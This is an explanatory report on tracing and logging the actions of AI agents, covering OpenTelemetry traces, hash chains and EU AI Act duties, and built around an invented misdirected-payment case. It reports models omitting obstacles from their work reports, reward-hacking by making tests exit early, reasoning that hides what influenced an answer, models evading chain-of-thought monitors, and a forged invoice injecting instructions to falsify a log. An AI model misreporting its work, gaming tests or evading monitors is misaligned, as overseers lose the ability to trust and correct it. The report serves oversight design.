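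The dispute also exposes a problem with incentives, because an agent that identifies itself honestly may be blocked while one that imitates Chrome gets in. *IDs for AI Systems* recommends that services for financial transactions limit how often agents without an ID can make requests, rather than block them. Agents could also carry an encrypted identifier that only an investigator can read. This would help assign responsibility without helping a shop block anyone, but it would not help a shop that only wanted to be careful.

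### Agents without a deployer

In the cases above, a company runs the agent. A user can also run one without a company by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, and connecting it to an open-source harness such as OpenClaw. Both can run on rented machines or the user's own. The table's entries for the deployer and the model developer then no longer apply.

If the purchasing firm had run its agent privately, it might have had better records than before. The email, the instruction to the sub-agent and the payment request would all have been on its own computer, provided somebody had switched logging on. This arrangement leaves the full record with the user, which is fine when the user wants to know what happened. But if the thief used a private agent to write the forged invoice, the thief has the only full record and can delete it.

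*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model's developer cannot fill the gap. The developer can release a monitor or a filter with the model, but anyone who has the model can easily switch it off. Users have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The developer cannot take the model back, either. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

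Someone who runs a model privately may not give up much capability. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models are only 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. It is much less clear how many people use them to run agents. Download counts are a poor measure, because one download can serve a whole company or sit unused. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, 23 of the 30 agents were entirely closed-source and 7 had an open-source framework or harness. But the index covers prominent products that work with little configuration, so it would miss an agent someone assembled at home. Private use is hard to measure and to oversee because it doesn't go through a company.

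Researchers have tried to build identifiers into the models themselves. Some watermarks change how a model picks its words, but a user who runs the model can turn this off. Others are embedded in the parameters, where they are harder to remove, but current watermarks for a model's outputs can become undetectable after common modifications such as fine-tuning or compression. Researchers have also tried to infer a model's ancestry from its parameters, though mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of pairwise comparisons.

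Casper and colleagues also reviewed the documentation of ten widely downloaded language-model families from 2025. None of it mentioned such provenance techniques as a safety measure, although the developers may have used some without reporting them. Even a perfect watermark would identify only the model behind an action, so an investigator would still need to find out who ran the model and what else it did.

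### Oversight by compute providers

Chan and colleagues propose that compute providers and tool providers stand in for the missing deployer. A compute provider could look for customers who seem to be running agents on a large scale and ask them to prove that they have adopted measures such as identifiers or logs. The proposal focuses on large deployments because they can greatly multiply one person's influence and use enough computing power to be noticeable. Renting hardware is also often cheaper than buying it, so many large users will be customers of a cloud company that can ask for this proof.

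A regulator who works through large computing facilities would miss small workloads. Hu and Rong give the example of a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer, running a compressed model with 27 billion parameters, which such a regulator would never see. A single agent on a rented machine would be almost as inconspicuous, and one agent is enough to do many kinds of harm. Writing a few hundred forged invoices, for example, takes very little computing power. A larger operator could divide its agents among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a small customer.

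Even when a customer is obviously large, the provider has to work out what the machines are doing. Heavy use of AI chips could come from a fleet of agents, a translation service or a company summarising its archives. Inspecting the customer's data would often settle the question, but customers expect the provider not to do so.

Sometimes the provider could not see an agent's activity even if it wanted to. Homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to process data without decrypting it, is not yet a serious obstacle to monitoring because, as Casper and colleagues report, existing frameworks can handle models with only tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than the model on the Mac Mini has. Trusted execution environments, which use hardware to isolate a program from the machine's owner, are a more practical way to prevent the provider from seeing the activity.

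Market concentration makes compute oversight more workable, because a government would need to deal with only a few large cloud companies, but it also makes oversight more dangerous. Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a handful of compute providers dominated the market, and warned that monitoring those providers' users would amount to monitoring much of society. A provider might infer sensitive information from how customers use its machines, even without reading their files, and a provider with poor security could leak what it had collected.

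Compute oversight is therefore best suited to finding very large deployments and questioning the people who run them. An investigator could learn almost nothing from it about what a particular agent did on a particular day.

### Conditions set by tool providers

A private agent still has to use other people's services to do most things that matter. Whatever model the purchasing agent ran on, it could not pay an invoice without a bank. Chan and colleagues suggest that tool providers admit only agents that meet certain conditions, such as carrying an identifier from a trusted deployer. This works for workloads of any size, even if no one can look inside the agent's computer.

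An agent can get around such a condition by using the service's website for humans, as Comet did when it shopped on Amazon. Services can respond with tests to distinguish people from software, but better AI systems are likely to pass them. For risky actions, a service could require proof of a human's identity, as banks already do when someone opens an account. Agents may then learn to forge documents or use stolen ones, and honest customers would have to identify themselves more often. Chan and colleagues expected many developers to use APIs anyway, because APIs are more convenient than imitating a person at a screen.

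Some evidence suggests that developers are taking more interest in the human route. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 tools developers had published through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to tools. "Action" tools, which change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein attributes the rise to general-purpose tools, such as those for operating a web browser or a computer.

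Stein's study is the source of a figure that often appears without explanation. Srikumar and Nguyen, for instance, cite it as the share of action tools that agents use. Stein measures usage by downloads, which show that somebody installed a tool but not that an agent ever called it. Download figures existed for only 3,854 of the 19,388 MCP servers, the small programs that make the tools available. They leave out servers that run remotely and many of the ready-made connectors in chatbots. Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Action tools made up 36% of the tools when counted by number published rather than by downloads.

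The study is decent evidence that developers increasingly install tools that can act, but weak evidence about how much of agents' work consists of actions. Better figures would have to come from the companies that handle the calls. Stein's method can still give early warning. For example, an unofficial tool for using Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built one into their own products. The UK's financial authorities also took part in a trial that tracked payment tools.

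Some agent activity never goes through a tool provider that could set conditions on it. An agent needs nobody's permission to write malicious code on its owner's computer, or to read public web pages and draft forged letters for a person to send. Tool providers can help when the agent tries to use the result.

Market concentration is a problem here too. If banks and shops admitted only agents from certified deployers, people would feel pressure to use those deployers, including ones that logged far more than necessary. Someone who needed an agent in a language that no certified deployer supported would have no agent they could use with those banks and shops. An open-source identifier system with cheap certification, like Let's Encrypt, would let people who run their own agents take part. It would probably have to certify the owner rather than the agent, since the owner can change the agent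 at any time.

Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting the requirement to dangerous tools, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and to businesses rather than private individuals. Alternatively, services could admit agents without identifiers, and the law could count compliance in the user's favour if something went wrong, as following health-privacy standards can reduce fines in the United States. That would give the purchasing firm a reason to identify its agent, but it would do little to persuade a thief who did not expect to be caught.

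## Recording what an agent did

The more of the agent's activity the software company recorded, the more anyone can find out about the misdirected payment three weeks later.

### What a log entry holds

A useful log entry for one step includes the time, the agent, the customer it acted for, and the versions of the model and harness. It includes what the model received, the tool it called, the values it sent, and the result. It also identifies the rule that permitted the step and anyone who approved it.

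Some of these are harder to record than they look. An agent, its sub-agent and a bank run on different computers whose clocks differ, so an investigator who sorts entries by time may put an effect before its cause. Errors in the recorded times are also common. OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for the data that programs emit about their own running. Its introductory page *Traces* contains a sample in which one step ends four hours after the task it belongs to, although every event in that step happened within a fraction of a second. Recording in each entry which step led to it is safer than relying on times.

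A deployer may also request a model by a general name and get a reply from a specific version. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* therefore has separate fields for the model requested and the model that generated the reply. The field for the model's provider is less reliable. Many companies offer their models through an interface that copies OpenAI's, so the logging code may record the wrong company.

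A harness version number doesn't fully identify an agent's configuration, because an employee can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch off an approval rule without changing the number. To record such changes, the harness can store each configuration once and put a short fingerprint of it in every log entry.

The log should also include failed and refused calls, because they distinguish an agent that made one payment from an agent that tried four forbidden payments first. An entry marked as successful means only that the software ran without an error. In OpenTelemetry's scheme, the payment into the stranger's account would have the same status as any other completed payment, because the bank's computer did what the agent asked.

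An approval entry needs to include what the approver saw. If an employee clicked "approve" on a screen that showed only the supplier's name and the amount, the employee did not check the account number, but an entry that says only "approved: yes" would suggest that they did.

It also helps to record what the log leaves out. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical trace record as including whether software scrubbed personal data from the logged text. Without that note, an investigator can't tell whether a blank field was always empty or was scrubbed.

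### A trace of the bad payment

Three identifiers turn separate entries into a trace. Every span has its own ID, the ID of its parent span and a trace ID that it shares with all the other spans in the task. The span without a parent is the root. Here is a short trace of the misdirected payment, with invented details:

| Span | Parent | Start | Operation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 09:14:02 | Purchasing agent handles an invoice | Task: process new invoices from the mailbox |
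| 2 | 1 | 09:14:03 | Read email | Invoice for €6,200, payable to a new account ending 7702 |
| 3 | 1 | 09:14:09 | Look up order | Supplier and amount match an open order |
| 4 | 1 | 09:14:15 | Start sub-agent | Instruction: confirm that this supplier is a genuine company. Reply: genuine |
| 5 | 4 | 09:14:18 | Sub-agent searches business register | Search: company name. Result: active, in good standing |
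| 6 | 1 | 09:14:31 | Pay invoice | €6,200 to account ending 7702. Rule: no approval needed below €10,000 |

Spans 2 and 6 contain the same account number, so the agent copied it correctly and the false number came from the email. Span 4 shows that the agent asked the sub-agent only whether the company was genuine, and the sub-agent followed that instruction.

Suppose the log lacked only the instruction in span 4. The firm could still see that the sub-agent had searched only for a company name, but not whether it had ignored a request to check the account or had never received one. The firm might well replace the sub-agent, leave the purchasing agent's instructions unchanged, and lose another €6,200 to the next forged invoice.

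The link between spans 4 and 5 can fail too. When one program calls another, it has to send its trace ID and span ID with the request so that the second program can attach its own spans to the same trace, as OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* explains. If the purchasing agent's harness did not send them, the sub-agent's search would start a separate trace, and an investigator would have to match the two records by time and guesswork.

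Work that starts long after the step that caused it may be recorded in a separate trace, as the payment might have been if the agent had queued it for Friday's batch. OpenTelemetry's span links can connect a span in one trace to a span in another, but they are optional.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

In July 2026, Srikumar and Nguyen called for a shared format for agent traces that would cover the model called, the tools used and the data accessed. OpenTelemetry already had draft names for most of this. Its conventions for generative AI define spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, calling a model, retrieving documents and executing a tool, and the fields for each span.

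Starting to use them takes little work. Greptime (2026), a database company, shows that a Python program calling OpenAI's models needs one extra import and one line of code to emit such spans. But the default settings omit most of what an investigator would want. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, logging software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, because they are often large and sensitive. The values an agent sends to a tool and the tool's result are also opt-in.

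With those defaults, the trace above would lose almost everything in its last column. The firm would learn that an agent read an email, looked up an order, started a sub-agent that searched a register, and paid an invoice, all without errors. Every ordinary payment that day would have left a trace with the same sequence of steps.

The defaults suit a programmer looking for a slow or broken step, who doesn't need to read customers' mail. *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, from TinyFish's company newsletter, makes this point and notes that the conventions have fields for an agent's name, ID and version, but none for who authorised it to act, whether a policy allowed a tool call, or whether a person approved the call. A company can add its own fields, but software built only for the standard names won't interpret them.

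OpenTelemetry lets a developer put the content on the spans, which suits testing, or store it elsewhere and put a reference on the span. It recommends the external store for live systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic, because that store can have its own access controls. An engineer could then see from span 2 that the agent read an email, but only an investigator could open the email.

The conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry marks the generative-AI fields as "Development", and in 2026 it moved them from its main collection to a separate repository, leaving only a notice at the old address (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). That repository had no official release by 21 August, according to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a post for the AI infrastructure company TrueFoundry. Wang lists operations for planning and for using memory among the current conventions, so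 the vocabulary is still growing.

OpenTelemetry told developers of existing software to keep emitting the old version of its conventions by default, and to emit the newest only when a user asks for it. Two companies can therefore follow the standard and still use different names for the same thing. An investigator who combines their logs and searches for only one name will miss the records that use the other. Anyone who keeps logs for months should record which version of the conventions each entry follows.

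### Why the agent should not write its own log

The easiest way to get a readable record is to ask the agent to write a summary at the end of a task. A busy manager will probably read that summary before any trace, but the agent can leave things out of it.

OpenAI found in November 2026 that its models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The quotation comes from the models' system card, the safety report released with them, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The omissions showed up in two tests, and an obstacle could be as simple as a missing file, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

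The finding doesn't show that the models meant to deceive anyone, since people also leave out dead ends when they write up a day's work. But an overseer needs to know about the missing file, and a harness that logs every attempt to open a file will record the failure whatever the agent writes later. The agent's summary is still worth keeping so that the overseer can check its claims against the harness's log.

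An agent that writes its own log can also be tricked into falsifying it. If the forged invoice contained hidden text telling the agent to record that it had phoned the supplier, a gullible agent might do so, but the harness's log would show no phone call.

The harness can also miss actions. If an agent can run code, the harness may record a single span for "ran a script" while the script contacts fifty websites. Many companies route their agents' requests through a gateway, a program that logs them and passes them on to models and tools. Wang, whose employer sells a gateway, concedes that gateways miss local tools and any call that bypasses them. For agents that can run code, the company also has to log activity at the operating system or network level.

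The tool provider's record is even better evidence, because neither the agent nor the deployer controls it. For example, the harness's log can show that it sent a request to pay €6,200, but only the bank's record can show that the request arrived and the money left the account.

### What written reasoning is worth as a record

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. Naik and colleagues want traces to include this reasoning. They argue that without it, the reasons for an action "become impossible to retrieve" and nobody can audit the agent afterwards. Their argument holds only if the written reasoning contains the agent's actual reasons.

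In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. It did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Most of the time, a log of the reasoning would have given a plausible explanation without the hint that had changed the answer.

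Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported more encouraging results the same year. They studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test program exit early so that it appeared to pass. A monitoring model that read only the actions caught 60% of the cheating, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. The two studies are compatible because a model can be influenced by a hint without mentioning it, but often writes out its plan when a cheat takes several steps to work out. Baker and colleagues also found that when they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it.

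In 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially less useful to monitors than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer model was also better at controlling what it wrote, scoring 60.9% compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the news site Forkast. Forkast also reports that GPT-6 Astra does part of its processing in internal loops that are harder to read. A log would miss this processing because it can hold only what the model writes. In November, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

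Some of these tests measured what a model could do when asked or pushed to evade a monitor, so they don't show how often its reasoning is misleading in everyday work. thezvi expects such monitoring will soon have little value "where it matters", but accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch individual sabotage attempts.

The value of written reasoning to an investigator depends on what it contains. Suppose the purchasing agent had written that the account differed from the one on file, but that asking for approval would delay the payment. That would be strong evidence of a serious fault, because it is hard to see why a model would invent it. An investigator could rely much less on a line saying that the supplier had passed all checks, and less still on the absence of any suspicious line.

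The text can also reveal things that an agent's actions would not. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on models that reason in writing about how they will be graded. But the section's heading refers to "verbalized" cases, and a log cannot capture a model's reasoning about its grader if the model does not write it down.

An agent's reasoning is worth storing, but it may not be accurate, so investigators should check it against the tool calls. An oversight scheme that would fail without the reasoning is fragile. Deployers may not have the original reasoning, because some laboratories return only a summary written by another model. In that case, the log should label it as a summary.

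### The cost of keeping everything

Srikumar and Nguyen argue that if a bank logs every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, the records become impractically expensive to retain and process.

A large deployment of 10,000 agents, each performing 200 steps a day, would produce 2 million steps a day. If each step adds 20 KB of new text, or about ten pages, the log grows by 40 GB a day. Over 183 days, roughly the six-month minimum that EU law sets for some logs, it reaches 7.3 TB, which a few ordinary hard drives could hold.

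The total grows quickly if the log stores the same text repeatedly. OpenTelemetry's field for a model's input holds the full chat history, which the harness usually resends at every step. If that history averages 400 KB, storing it each time takes 800 GB a day, or 146 TB over 183 days, almost all of it duplicate text. The harness can instead store each message once and list which messages the model received at each step. The list is necessary because harnesses often shorten or summarise old messages to save space, and an investigator has to know what was still in the model's input.

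A company with 10,000 agents can afford to store even 146 TB. At an assumed price of 2 cents per gigabyte per month, that costs about $2,900 a month, or $100 a day, and the 7.3 TB version costs about $150 a month. Running the agents costs far more. A 400 KB history is roughly 100,000 tokens, the chunks of text by which laboratories charge. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, or $0.40 if the model has recently processed the same text. Even at the lower price, input alone would cost 4 cents a step and $80,000 a day across all the agents. If the model were a hundred times cheaper, storage would still be a small part of the total cost.

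Srikumar and Nguyen's argument therefore fails for retaining text at this scale, but it is stronger for images. An agent that operates a web browser may take a screenshot at every step, and 2 million screenshots a day at 1 MB each come to 366 TB over the same period. Commercial logging services may also cost far more than plain storage because they index the data for quick searching.

Their claim is much stronger for processing. Having Astra read the 20 KB of new text from each step at full price would cost another $80,000 a day, as much as the agents' own input. But a company can store everything and read very little of it, which is how most archives work. The more serious objection to keeping everything is that the store would contain every email and contract the agents had touched, so a thief would need to break into only one place.

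Srikumar and Nguyen recommend logging more when the stakes are high, and recording meaningful events instead of every reasoning step and tool call. Matching the logging to the stakes is sensible, since an agent that summarises meetings needs less of a record than one that moves money. But recording only meaningful events is risky, because a designer choosing which of the six spans to keep would surely keep the payment and might well drop the search of a public register, which changes nothing and reveals nothing private. That search is one of the two entries that show how little the sub-agent checked.

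They also point to network security, where engineers coped with heavy traffic by recording perhaps one packet in a thousand. Such sampling works well for finding trends but badly for explaining a single loss. As a compromise, OpenTelemetry's design lets software send the full content to an external store even for spans that the sampling leaves out.

### Making changes detectable

If the software company edited span 4 after the complaint to add a check of the account number, a tamper-evident log would make the edit detectable.

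Such a log relies on a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces a 32-byte hash. Changing a single digit of an account number gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same hash.

Traccia, the product that Naik and colleagues describe, attaches SHA-256 hashes to OpenTelemetry traces and packages them as evidence of compliance. A hash stored beside an entry gives little protection on its own, because anyone who can change the entry can also replace the hash.

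A hash chain makes this harder by having each hash depend on everything before it. Write H for the hash function, eᵢ for the i-th entry and hᵢ for the i-th link of the chain, with h₀ as an agreed starting value:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(eᵢ))

The symbol ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. To check the log, an auditor starts at h₀, recomputes every link and compares the results with the stored links. If someone edits only entry 4, the fourth link no longer matches. If they also replace the fourth link, the fifth won't match, and so on to the end of the log.

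But the software company could quickly recompute the whole chain after its edit, and the new chain would be consistent. To catch this, somebody outside the company must already hold one of the later links. In a step called anchoring, the company sends its latest link to the customer, an auditor or a public ledger, say every hour. An edited history would then produce a different link from the one the outsider holds. The company can still rewrite entries made since the last anchor, so frequent anchoring leaves fewer entries it can change. The outsiders also have to compare the links they receive, or the company could keep one log for the customer and a different one for the auditor.

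A chain is slow for checking a single entry. To prove that the firm's payment is in a log of a million entries, the company may have to supply the hashes of all the later ones, up to 32 MB of data. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, is far more economical. With eight entries it works like this:

1. Hash each entry, which gives eight hashes.
2. Join neighbouring hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives four.
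3. Repeat, which gives two and then one. The last hash is the root, and the company anchors it outside.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company supplies entry 3, the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The customer hashes entry 3, joins the result with the hash of entry 4, and hashes the pair, then repeats this step with each of the other two hashes to compute the root. If the computed root matches the anchored one, entry 3 was in the log when the company anchored the root.

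Eight entries need three hashes because 2³ is 8. A million entries need about 20, since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, and 20 hashes of 32 bytes take up 640 bytes. All 2 million steps that the 10,000 agents take in a day would need 21 hashes.

The proof also lets the firm check its own entry without reading any other customer's. But if an entry is short and predictable, someone could hash every likely version and see which one matches. The company can prevent this by adding a random value to each entry before hashing it, as long as it keeps that value secret from other customers.

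Hashes can show that a log was deleted, but they can't prevent the deletion or restore the log. To prevent deletion, the company needs separate write permissions. The harness should be able to add entries but not change or remove them, the agent should have no access to the log's storage, and the people who run the agent should not also administer the log. Keeping a copy with another party also helps, because the company can then recover the log if it is deleted.

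### Entries that were never made

Even a perfect tamper-evident log shows only that its entries have not changed since the company anchored them. If a bug in the harness wrote "account verified" for every supplier, the chain would preserve those false entries. It would also contain no record of any step that never reached the log.

Log entries can go missing without anyone tampering with them. In September 2024 Microsoft lost several weeks of some customers' security logs, including records of who had signed in to their systems. By Microsoft's account, a fix to its log collection service triggered a second bug, in the programs that collect log data on each machine and upload it. Some of these programs stopped uploading. They kept saving new entries locally, but when the limited local storage filled up, they overwrote the oldest ones. Restarting a program recovered the entries it still held,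 but the overwritten ones were permanently lost.

Microsoft said that an attack did not cause the missing log entries. But if an intruder had entered a customer's systems that month, the customer might have had no record of it. A hash chain at the receiving end would have passed every check, because the entries that arrived were genuine.

Some gaps in a log are easy to find. If the harness numbers each entry as it creates it, a jump from 4,116 to 4,190 shows that 73 entries are missing. If it also sends a short signal every minute, even when the agents are idle, a missing signal means a fault. Neither measure would reveal a step that the harness didn't detect, such as a script contacting a website.

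## Legal duties to log, retention, access and privacy

The firm that lost €6,200 would probably find that no AI law required anyone to log its purchasing agent's actions. The EU's AI Act sets detailed logging duties, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are either safety components in products such as medical devices and lifts, or systems used for listed purposes, which include hiring, credit scoring, border control and marking exams. Paying a company's invoices is not on the list, so the firm would have to rely on its contract with the software company. The Act does cover the hiring agent that Chan and colleagues describe, which screens résumés and decides whom to employ.

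### Who has to keep logs under the AI Act

The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. *Article 12* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an annotated copy of the article on record-keeping, defines both terms. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, so the term does not mean the company that operates an agent and serves it to users. If a software company sells a hiring agent to a retailer, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer, even if the agent runs entirely on the software company's servers. People who use an agent for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers, so someone who runs an open-weight agent at home for private errands has none of a deployer's duties.

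General-purpose agents are harder to classify because whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider states in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. An office assistant does not become high-risk just because somebody could ask it to rank job applicants. But under Article 25, a business that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A retailer that sets up a general office agent to screen résumés might be responsible for the agent's logging design, even though it wrote none of the software. It is unclear whether typing one such instruction into a chat window would be enough to transfer those duties.

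The main duties are these:

| Article | Who must act | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 14 | Provider, with the deployer supplying the staff | Make it possible for people to follow the system's operation, override it and stop it |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
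| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks and incidents, and keep the logs under its own control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs of events relevant to spotting risks or substantial changes to the system, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a hiring agent, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

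A log that is adequate for an engineer may still be inadequate for an investigator. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual record of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to comply in high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. It attributes many serious failures to confused roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. This explanation is convincing, since an ordinary log of a recruiter approving 200 rejections in ten minutes would contain every approval but no record of whether the recruiter reviewed the cases. The paper's legal claim is more debatable. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system, but only the biometric rule expressly requires the log to identify who checked a result.

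The retention duty also depends on who controls the logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to keep automatic logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and Article 19 limits the provider's duty in the same way. If the software company hosts the hiring agent and gives the retailer a list of recommended candidates, the retailer may have almost no logs to keep. The software company may have none if the retailer runs the agent on its own machines. Neither duty covers the records of outside tool providers, such as a job board the agent searches.

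### Reporting incidents

A provider must report a serious incident within 15 days after it, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The European Commission's *Article 73* shortens the limit to 10 days if someone has died, and to two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and before telling the authorities it may not alter the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. For an agent whose harness changes every week, this means saving the exact configuration before anyone tries repairs.

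The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Serious incidents also include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring agent can count. But the 15-day deadline starts only when somebody notices the incident. If the bias takes four years to show, the provider can meet the deadline even though it has already deleted most of the relevant logs.

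### When the duties start

Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

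The delay covers the chapter sections that contain Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26. It does not include Articles 72 and 73, which have formally applied since August 2026. However, the article that defines a high-risk system is also postponed, so it is unclear whom, if anyone, the incident duties bind before December 2027.

Older systems get a further exemption. If a provider has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it can go on selling the same type and model without complying, unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is uncertain how the exemption will work for agents, because a new model or set of tools could well count as a significant design change, but providers have an incentive to call each update minor.

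The Omnibus also dropped a planned binding template for monitoring AI systems after sale. The European Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first duties start.

### The logging standard

ISO/IEC 24970, a draft international standard for AI system logging, gives engineers more detail than Article 12. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article from the German electrical engineering association VDE, describes the draft. Routine operation, automated checks and human interventions trigger logging. The logs include times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs, along with many details about errors, such as retries, fallbacks and recovery steps. The draft sets no fixed format and calls for long-term retention only where a law or regulation requires it.

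The emphasis on errors suits a machine that breaks down. It would have helped less with the misdirected payment, because every step succeeded. In a case like that, much would depend on how fully the company recorded routine operation.

Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached the final-draft stage. Its European companion, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage, when national bodies comment. The European document has more legal weight because a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. If that date holds, companies would have six months to adapt, but delays to the standards have already caused the law to be postponed.

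### Securities firms and Singapore

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers and dealers to keep their business communications for at least three years, and some other records for six. A firm that stores records electronically must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or use a system that logs every change and deletion with the time and the person responsible, so that an examiner can recreate the original.

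Whether the rule applies depends on the type of firm and record, so nobody has to decide whether a piece of software is high-risk. If a broker's agent emails a client, the firm almost certainly has to keep the email. It is less clear whether the rule covers the agent's reasoning or the database searches behind the email. Since 2021 the SEC has fined firms more than $2 billion, mainly because staff discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps that the firms did not archive. Employees who use unapproved agents could create the same gap in a firm's records.

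Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework deals with agents directly. It advises organisations to decide what their monitoring is for before they choose what to log, and to prioritise high-risk actions such as financial transactions. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to control its agents, but the framework is voluntary, so companies that would prefer to have no records can ignore it.

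### How long to keep a log

Six months is long enough for the misdirected payment, which came to light after three weeks. It is much too short for some forms of bias. Suppose a hiring agent invites 20% of applicants from one group to interview and 17% of equally qualified applicants from another. The standard formula for how many applicants from each group an auditor needs, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, is

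n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.17, n is about 2,600 per group. A company that receives 50 applications a month from each group would have 300 from each after six months, and would need more than four years of records to reach 2,600.

Instead of four years of transcripts, the auditor needs only a short record for each applicant, with the date, the agent's version, the applicant's group and qualifications, and the outcome. A company could therefore delete full transcripts after six months, keep the short records for several years and keep totals for longer. But by the time a difference between groups shows up, the transcripts that might explain it would be gone. Keeping a small random sample of old transcripts would help, as would saving each version of the agent so that an auditor can test it again with invented applicants.

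Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as it needs them for a stated purpose. The Omnibus confirms that the GDPR applies alongside the AI Act, and the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs does not apply where other law provides otherwise. A planned test for hiring bias, with a calculation of how many records it needs, is a much better purpose under the GDPR than the chance that the data might be needed one day.

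The rules are even stricter if the groups are ethnic. An article added by the Omnibus lets companies process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and no other party may have access. Nine companies of the size above could find the bias within six months by pooling their applicants' records, but the ban on access by other parties would prevent this. They could probably still combine their totals, because a table with hundreds of people in each cell does not reveal anyone's ethnicity.

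### Who may read it, and in what detail

Several parties have a reasonable claim to read a hiring agent's log. The retailer wants to check its own recruitment, and the software company wants to fix faults. An applicant has a right under the GDPR to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, but the EU's AI Office will do so when one company or group makes both the model and the system built on it, as when an AI laboratory sells its own agent. The Office can demand information, inspect premises and order a company to retain data.

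Under the rewritten Article 77, equality bodies request documents from the market surveillance authority, which asks the company for them where necessary. Equality bodies keep any powers they have under other laws to ask the company directly.

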